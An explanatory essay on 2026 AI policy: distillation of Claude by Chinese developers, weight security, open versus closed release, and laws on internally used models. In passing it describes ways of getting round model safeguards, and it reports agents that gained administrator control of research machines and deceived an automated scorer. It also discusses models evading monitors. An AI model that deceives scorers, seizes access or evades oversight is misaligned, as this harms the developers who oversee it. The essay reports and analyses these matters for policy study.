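In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives evidence for each case, including account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and MiniMax requests whose timing matched the company's published product plans. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

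By September Anthropic was accusing seven companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much larger numbers for most of them, although the periods differ:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
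| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Anthropic had first accused Alibaba in a letter to American senators dated 10 June. In it, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The September figure for May to July is at least 122 million higher. Either the campaign grew several times larger after Anthropic reported it, or Anthropic missed most of it at first. A host can evidently detect distillation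 without being able to stop it or measure it reliably.

Anthropic's September report also accuses Moonshot of deceiving its customers by passing almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. People who run downloaded weights on their own servers don't face this risk, because they know which model is handling their data.

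### The Chinese reply

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters or the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about the June letter, and no public denial by the company has come to light. Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

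China's Ministry of Commerce denied American accusations about Kimi K3, saying they "lack any actual evidence". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

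Anthropic agrees that distillation is an ordinary technique, which developers routinely use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal and is common outside China too. Anthropic objects to companies using it covertly on a competitor's model, through false accounts and in breach of contract. The two sides can therefore agree that the technique is ordinary and still disagree about what happened.

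Anthropic has the better evidence about what happened, although outsiders have to trust its reading of its own logs. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, backed the accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory that named six companies. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

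### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers "to within a few months" of American ones, but not level with them. The measured capability lag fits that claim, but it would look the same if Chinese developers had got that close mainly through their own research.

The ministry's argument about timing is partly convincing for K3. The American agencies say Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3's launch, because the US government's order had kept it offline for most of June. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but those answers cannot explain most of K3's ability. Older Claude models could have contributed more, and most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to the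 older Opus models.

K3 came close to the American models on general programming tests but was much weaker at building exploits, which may be a result of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. The filters give only partial protection, because Anthropic found in its experiments that general reasoning carries over. A model trained on another model's answers can therefore gain dangerous abilities that those answers hardly touch on, and it does not inherit the safeguards of the company hosting the original.

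Strong defences at one company may only send a distiller to a competitor. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of the safeguards. It then turned to another American company's best model, which it judged less well protected, and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

Restricting access to a model does more to prevent direct copying. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed comparably to Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking test. Moonshot may have learned something from Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, or from other companies' models. It had also done much more training of its own. The restriction kept this level of ability out of public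 hands for months rather than years.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which is the clearest sign that distillation matters. Computing power may matter at least as much. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and it expects to take a year or more if new American rules cut off its access to chips in overseas datacenters.

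### Defences against distillation

A single request from a distiller can look harmless, so hosts look for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from many accounts, all focused on one skill. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them, because a distiller can easily replace accounts that the company bans one by one. Anthropic can also require proof of identity, and it shares warning signs with other developers and cloud providers.

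Hosts can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Distillers have also tried to make Claude reveal more by editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to its reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, new accounts that connect their own software to Claude cannot make these edits.

The American agencies recommend going further and secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it. Anthropic apologised in June for treating people developing AI models in a similar way. SecureWorld warns that a legitimate heavy user can look like a distiller, and may now wonder whether its answers are getting worse. The agencies would exempt safety researchers and outside evaluators from the secrecy, but a host would first have to recognise them.

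### Security levels for weights

Defences against distillation do nothing to stop someone from stealing the weights. Companies and researchers discuss protection against theft using a scale from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct types of attack. RAND estimated which attackers could carry out each type, and defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand:

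| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

A company at SL3 should be able to keep out a ransomware gang but could still lose its weights to a determined state. To reach a higher level, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people access them, and control what leaves the machines that hold them. Limiting outgoing data helps because the weights are so large. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so copying them all at one megabyte per second would take about 16 days. A small group of machines can still serve users under that limit because text answers are tiny by comparison. But the delay helps only if somebody notices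 the theft in time, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers don't publicly state which security level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI on protecting datacenters and weights. It seems unlikely that any has reached SL5, because the first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. The standard describes defences that could plausibly defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Other evidence suggests that security is unfinished. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of some of its research machines in July, and Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model to improve its security.

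Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the owner would still have its copy and might not notice the theft, and a state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

### Whether theft is worse than open release

A secret theft gives one attacker an unfiltered model while everyone else remains unprepared. Open release gives the same model to both the attacker and defenders, so defenders learn what attacks to expect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers while investigating the July break-in, so that no attacker data or exposed credentials left them. Defenders can do this with published weights but not with weights that only the owner and a thief have.

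The argument applies best to an internal-only model, since outside defenders can't use it. They can already use a hosted model with its filters on. If the owner discovers the theft, it can warn likely victims and give them a less restricted version, as Anthropic did for the Glasswing partners before it expected attackers to have similar models.

Open release also gives the weights to attackers who could never have stolen them. Suppose someone who secretly stole the model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and publication would help defenders prepare well enough to cut that to 10%. Suppose each additional attacker who downloads the model has a 1% chance, even against prepared defenders. With 11 additional attackers, the total risk is just under 20%, so publication is slightly safer than the secret theft. With 12 it is slightly more dangerous, and with 100 the risk is about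 67%. These percentages are invented to illustrate that publication has to help defenders a great deal to offset even a modest number of new attackers.

The number of attackers matters less when only a state could do the harm. In his July statement, Amodei says the most dangerous model may be one "trained in secret" and given only to China's military and security services. Those services could use a stolen model in the same way. Publishing the stolen model would alert other governments, but it would do little for people under surveillance, who have neither the state's computing power nor the freedom to use the model against the state.

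A thief's advantage also shrinks as other developers catch up. Someone who stole Mythos 5 in June would have had it without filters for about five months before K3.1 Pro made comparable hacking ability available to everyone. The advantage could last longer if the thief took a model that the company used only internally.

Keeping a model's weights private can be safer than publishing them even if a theft would do more harm, because publication makes release certain, while a theft might never happen. If a theft would do twice as much harm as publication, keeping the weights private is safer on this count as long as the chance of theft is below 50%. Outsiders can hardly estimate that chance while companies keep their security levels secret.

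## The 2026 dispute over whether openness makes AI safer

Developers usually defend keeping weights private as a safety measure. In July 2026 more than 200 companies signed a letter arguing that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe. They were responding to reports that the Trump administration, alarmed by Kimi K3, might ban Chinese open-weight models.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter dated 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft (2026) published the same letter with additional signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let many people look for faults. They also argue that open weights give defenders the same abilities as attackers and keep a critical technology from depending on a few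 providers.

Many signatories also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while some of its biggest closed-developer customers are designing their own chips. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones. OpenAI sells mostly closed models, but it may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. Eight of the eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in Project Glasswing also signed. They had accepted early access to a restricted model in April, so they evidently did not object to every restriction.

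Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with cheap open ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What the two sides agree on

Neither side wants a general ban on open-weight models. Amodei wrote that stopping American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals. Both sides also accept that nobody can withdraw weights once they are public.

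Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, cites this conclusion but leaves out the condition. The omission matters because the guide covers frontier models, which are the ones in dispute.

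For those models, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release, whether the weights are open or closed. He thinks the tests would work only if they were global and included China. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about whether developers should have to test for danger before a release or governments should have to show harm before restricting one.

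### Finding faults and fixing them

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that users of a closed model get its text and sometimes the probability the model assigned to that text. Researchers with the weights can also see the probability of every possible output and the model's internal calculations. This access is enough for many studies of why a model behaves as it does, but tracing a fault to its source often requires the training data too.

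Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite DeepSeek R1 as an open-weight model that let independent researchers do safety work close to the frontier. Outside testers of closed models need the developer's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many get only an ordinary customer's access or a short look, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose which questions the outside investigators could study.

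Outsiders can find serious faults in a model without access to its weights. In April 2025 they found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which people download more than 3 million times a month. If someone found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anybody install it.

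Faults are therefore easier to find when weights are open, but easier to fix for everyone when a model is hosted. The signatories also claim that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards, which Amodei disputes. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safe, and report that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers may still discover methods on open models that hosts can use on closed ones, but outsiders can learn less this way about the strongest models, because developers keep those models' weights private.

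### Attack and defence in software

The signatories' second argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In July, for example, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with hosted models, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The work required sending the models real attack commands, and Hugging Face found that the hosts' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

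Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let defenders work "without asking anyone’s permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, and the company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. A host can also approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic began doing in October. But a company that has not applied before an attack may have to wait for approval when it needs the model most.

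Attackers use open models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems attack software with how well they repair it. Seven systems were given tasks in five software environments whose solutions were not public, so the systems could not have memorised them. Attack scores were higher in three environments and repair scores in two. The table shows the average scores of five of the systems, on a scale from 0 to 1.

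| Model | Weights | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Both open-weight models were much better at attacking software than repairing it, but so was Opus 5. The scores are only a rough guide, because the researchers judged attacks and repairs by different standards and chose software they knew well. Some repairs also seemed to work but left the software vulnerable. In 92 of 524 checks made after a defender had stopped the first attack, a different attack succeeded.

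Other experiments look better for defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents repaired 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion. In another test it cites, a model that a company could run on its own machines defended as well as a frontier model. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit from an open model well behind the frontier.

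These experiments do not show that wide access reliably favours either side. They also leave out the human work of checking and installing fixes, which delayed Glasswing.

### Whom a delay holds back

Withholding a model helps only if it delays attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to separate well-funded attackers from casual ones. A state or a large criminal group may be able to steal a withheld model, copy it or find a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software probably cannot.

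Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant yearly rate. If that rate is r, the chance of finding one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The baseline rates are 0.95 for well-funded attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

If everyone could use the weights as soon as they were published, immediate publication would raise access from 61% to 100% for well-funded attackers and from 50% to 100% for defenders, so it would help defenders more. But it would also raise access from nearly 0% to 100% for casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get the model. The result therefore depends on how much harm casual attackers could do.

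These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that each of the model's four release policies is best under some set of rates. The calculation shows that both sides can be partly right, because restriction can hold back defenders more than it holds back a hostile state while still stopping thousands of less capable criminals.

A programmer who blogs as antirez argues that leaks are more dangerous than releases. Developers test open models before publishing them, and usually publish them after similarly capable models have been available online for some time, whereas one insider could leak a secret model without warning. The delay before an open release gives defenders time, but they may have had access only to a filtered version of the earlier model, as most did with Fable 5 before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

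### Why biology is different

A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days and send the fix to customers over the internet, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines.

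Giving defenders the same model might help them design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. An attacker would not have to wait for any of that. The signatories' argument about defence is therefore much weaker for biology than for software. Amodei presents the danger as a worry rather than an established fact, and wants tests before release to settle whether it is real.

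An open model does not have to include dangerous biology, though. Antirez suggests filtering some branches of science out of its training data, as Moonshot did with hacking material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for narrow topics, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. If tests showed that the filtering had worked and would last, the public could have most of the benefits described in the letter without this risk.

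### Dependence on a few suppliers

The June shutdown of Fable 5 supports the signatories' warning about "single points of failure", where one supplier's problem stops everyone who depends on it. Kahn cites a report that the shutdown helped prompt the British government to study what the country would lose without access to American frontier models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that even a smaller change, Anthropic's new rule on keeping data for 30 days, made developers question whether they could safely build on any one closed provider.

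A company with its own copy of an open model can keep working through a shutdown. But Tse and colleagues warn that a fault in a popular open model can cause failures across all the products built on it. Suppose 1,000 companies use one model and an attacker finds a way to trick it. The attacker can try the trick on all of them, and each has to install its own fix. A host could correct the model for all 1,000 at once, though a mistake in the correction would also reach all of them. Using several independent models, open or closed, protects against both problems.

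Open weights do not end dependence on the developer either. On 20 November John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, warned in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They compared the trend with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

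IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details about two of the companies the lawmakers investigated. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash, which also signed the July letter, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

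The chairmen worry that the terms will get worse once companies are committed. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under such a restriction, Airbnb and DoorDash would keep the copies they already have but lose access to later versions, so their copies would fall further behind the frontier. A customer using a hosted model can lose the current version as well.

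DoorDash's estimates suggest that leaving would be inconvenient but possible, so the comparison with Huawei seems somewhat overstated. The chairmen have a point that an altered, renamed model inside another product is harder to trace than network equipment. They want American developers to offer open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and they do not recommend returning to closed models.

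### Open weights and concentrated computing power

The letter's signatories expect open weights to spread power by letting more companies compete. In an August post on the social network X, Amodei agreed that open weights help somewhat but argued that they shift power towards "those with the most compute and chips". In his view, AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources used to build them.

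Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 needs a large server to run it, and an organisation with more servers can run more copies. An outsider with the same model and a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's computing power could run three agents, compared with the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic was running in August. Nvidia would gain if power shifted towards chip suppliers, though the signatories partly address the problem by asking the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

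Open weights do more to limit a company's power over its customers. A business that can switch to an open model can refuse a price rise or an unwelcome rule, even if it could never train a competing model. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could put pressure on prices. But customers' ability to switch does little to stop an AI company from misusing its own agents internally, because the company can do that without their cooperation.

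Amodei would rather limit AI companies through public institutions, which he compares to courts that protect the powerless. He favours rules that slow the largest developers and spare smaller ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, responds that a regulator would make companies queue for approval and that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers compete despite safety rules. Sacks's objection is a reason to design the rules carefully, but open weights alone cannot limit companies in the way Amodei wants institutions to. A regulator could restrict what a company does with its own computing power, if it can find out what the company is doing.

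### A research commons and a more resilient society

Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, two of the companies that signed the letter, had proposed a third approach in June: a research commons. This would be a shared institution where scientists from many organisations would have leading models and enough computing power to study them. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" because he takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he also objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier.

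Unlike open release, a commons would let independent researchers study a dangerous model without making its weights public, and would give them the computing power to do so. They could also work at the frontier without joining a private company. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

Cost is a serious obstacle for the commons. Konwinski estimates that the full cost of training a new frontier model is billions of dollars, and concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons might need those companies to share their models, which would make it partly dependent on them. It would also have to guard the weights it held and decide which researchers to admit. Konwinski does not trust private companies to make these decisions alone, so the commons would need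 a fairer way to make them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For software, this could mean paying maintainers to fix flaws faster. In medicine, they suggest looking for ways to speed up drug testing, including doing more of it by computer simulation.

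Resilience would help whether attackers used a published model, a stolen one or a hosted one that had escaped its operator. It would also reduce the harm from a mistaken decision to publish. But Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and this applies to hospitals, regulators and software maintainers. Temporarily restricting the most dangerous models could give them time to prepare, as Glasswing tried to do, but this would help only if they used the time to build defences.

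## What the law requires for models that are never released

A regulator can restrict what a company does with a private model only if it knows the model exists. Regulators learn about most products when they go on sale. A law that applies only once a product is sold doesn't cover a model that a company only uses internally.

Stix and colleagues found that some laws distinguish "placing on the market", which means supplying a product to others, from "putting into service", which can include a company's own use. A law that covers only products placed on the market may miss models used only internally. Kwon and Casper cite a US federal bill, introduced in September 2025, that defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules could not affect a model used only inside the company. The bill would also require developers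 to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask.

Companies can use a model for a long time before outsiders hear of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

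### Three laws that mention or may cover internal use

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that cover more than the sale of AI models. The two state laws are nearly identical. All three measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue |
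| Main duty for internal use | Publish a safety plan and summarise risk assessments every three months | The same, plus registration | Assess and reduce serious risks, if the Act covers the use |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
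| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A large developer that deploys a new model must publish a report that includes a summary of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish this report for a model that only its own staff use. But its published safety plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must explain how the company protects unreleased weights. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.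 The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's open-records law.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on that scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt and most of the agents' deception was aimed at an automated scorer.

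A company also breaks the law if it does not follow its own safety plan. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. The law may therefore penalise a careful company for missing a target that a careless one never set.

California relies partly on employees to reveal what the summaries leave out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. An engineer who notices an agent behaving suspiciously while doing other work has to rely on more general employment law. New York's act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's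 suspicions.

### How the AI Act might apply to internal use

The European rules are harder to interpret, because the AI Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model plus the software and tools that let it do something. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds one argument for covering internal models more persuasive than the others:

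1. To get useful work out of a model, a company normally builds it into a system with access to tools, code and computing power.
2. When staff start using that system, the company has put it into service.
3. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

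The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose model only sorts its office files could probably rely on this exemption, but it would be harder for a company whose model builds its next commercial product. The recital also states that models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for serious, wide-reaching danger, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports covering frontier models used only internally, but a recital only guides how the Act's binding articles are interpreted.

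Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper think neither covers a model that a company uses to speed up its commercial work. They read Article 2(6) as meant for systems such as those built to study AI safety, and Article 2(8) as covering what happens before any use begins, internal or external.

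The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply another way. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of these risks. They must also guard against insiders and against models that copy their own weights. But for models used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mostly a high-level description of the company's safety process, because the Code requires detailed reports only on models placed on the market. If Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 is right, a company could have to submit a detailed report on an internal model too.

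### One model, used for six months and never sold

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. From January to June 2027, its staff, including some in New York and Dublin, use the model to write training software and run experiments. In July the company replaces the model.

The model is well above California's threshold. The company has to apply its safety plan and would normally send the state two summaries covering the six months. But SB 53 lets a company choose another "reasonable schedule". If this company chose to report every six months, its only summary might arrive after it had stopped using the model.

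New York would require similar summaries, and the company would also have to register before using the model there. From the registration, the state would learn that the company works on frontier models, but not which ones it has or what they can do. The act might not apply if the company kept the model and all its users out of New York, because the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

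Training the model took thirty times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. While the company is only testing the model, the exclusion for research and testing probably applies. By Pistillo's argument, the Act would apply once engineers in Dublin rely on the model for their daily work. It might apply even if the company ran the model only in California and sent the results to Dublin, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU. The company could reply that its staff used the model only for research. If regulators accepted that, the company would have no obligations under the Act for the model. Otherwise, it would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

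One violation in California could cost the company up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue, while a European fine could reach about $60 million. Under all three laws, the public could go the whole six months without learning that the model existed.

### The same model released as open weights

If the company published the weights in July instead, there would be much less doubt about which rules applied. Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53 because it makes the model available to others for "use, modification, copying". By release day the company would have to publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions, a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders had helped with them. New York requires a similar report. Neither California nor New York requires an official to approve the release first.

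The AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models under free and open-source licences from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of the imagined model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, would have the same duties as the developer of a closed model of that size. A smaller model might not qualify if its licence restricted commercial use, as some recent Chinese licences do.

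The laws are less useful after the release. The company must still report serious incidents it discovers, and the European Commission can order it to withdraw the model, but existing copies would stay in use. Someone who removes the model's refusals with a little extra training does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used.

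All three regimes therefore give the public more information about a released model than about one kept inside the company. This gives a company that wants to avoid questions a reason not to release its model, although lost sales would usually matter more.

### Gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses in these laws and the federal bill. Their scope is unclear, they assume that models change only occasionally, and regulators lack the information to check what companies tell them.

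American laws are also unclear in scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to review its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the amount of computing power or the importance of the work, so the company can decide for itself when a long experiment has become extensive use.

Models used internally can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January, then trains a little every day and connects to more tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to report under the company's own criteria. The European Code asks for a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, such as when it gains access to more tools. This rule suits gradual change better than reassessing on a fixed date,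 but the developer still decides which changes are material.

Better definitions would do least to fix the lack of information. The state laws require summaries but not the test results behind them, and they give officials no independent way to check the summaries. Regulators with wider powers may need to know how much computing power went into a model and how staff use it before they can show that a law covers it, but they may have no right to demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. New York's register partly solves this problem by making developers identify themselves.

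### What companies could disclose

Two proposals from April 2026 would make the reports more informative. Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would consider separately what the model might do on its own and what a malicious employee might do with it, covering means, motive and opportunity for each. Evidence of the model's motive could include tests that tempt it to misbehave when nobody appears to be watching. For employees, the company would describe its vetting and any past security violations.

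Charnock and colleagues prefer a shorter list of facts that companies could report in a standard form. It includes the share of its internal computing power a company devotes to these models, how long agents work without human direction, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. A regulator could track such figures over time. A fall in expert review from 60% of changes to 5% in a year would be a warning even if no accident had happened.

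Disclosure could help the wrong people. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company's use of computing power may reveal its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards automated research could make rivals hurry to do the same. A description of monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues add that an account of the defences against insiders could guide a dishonest employee.

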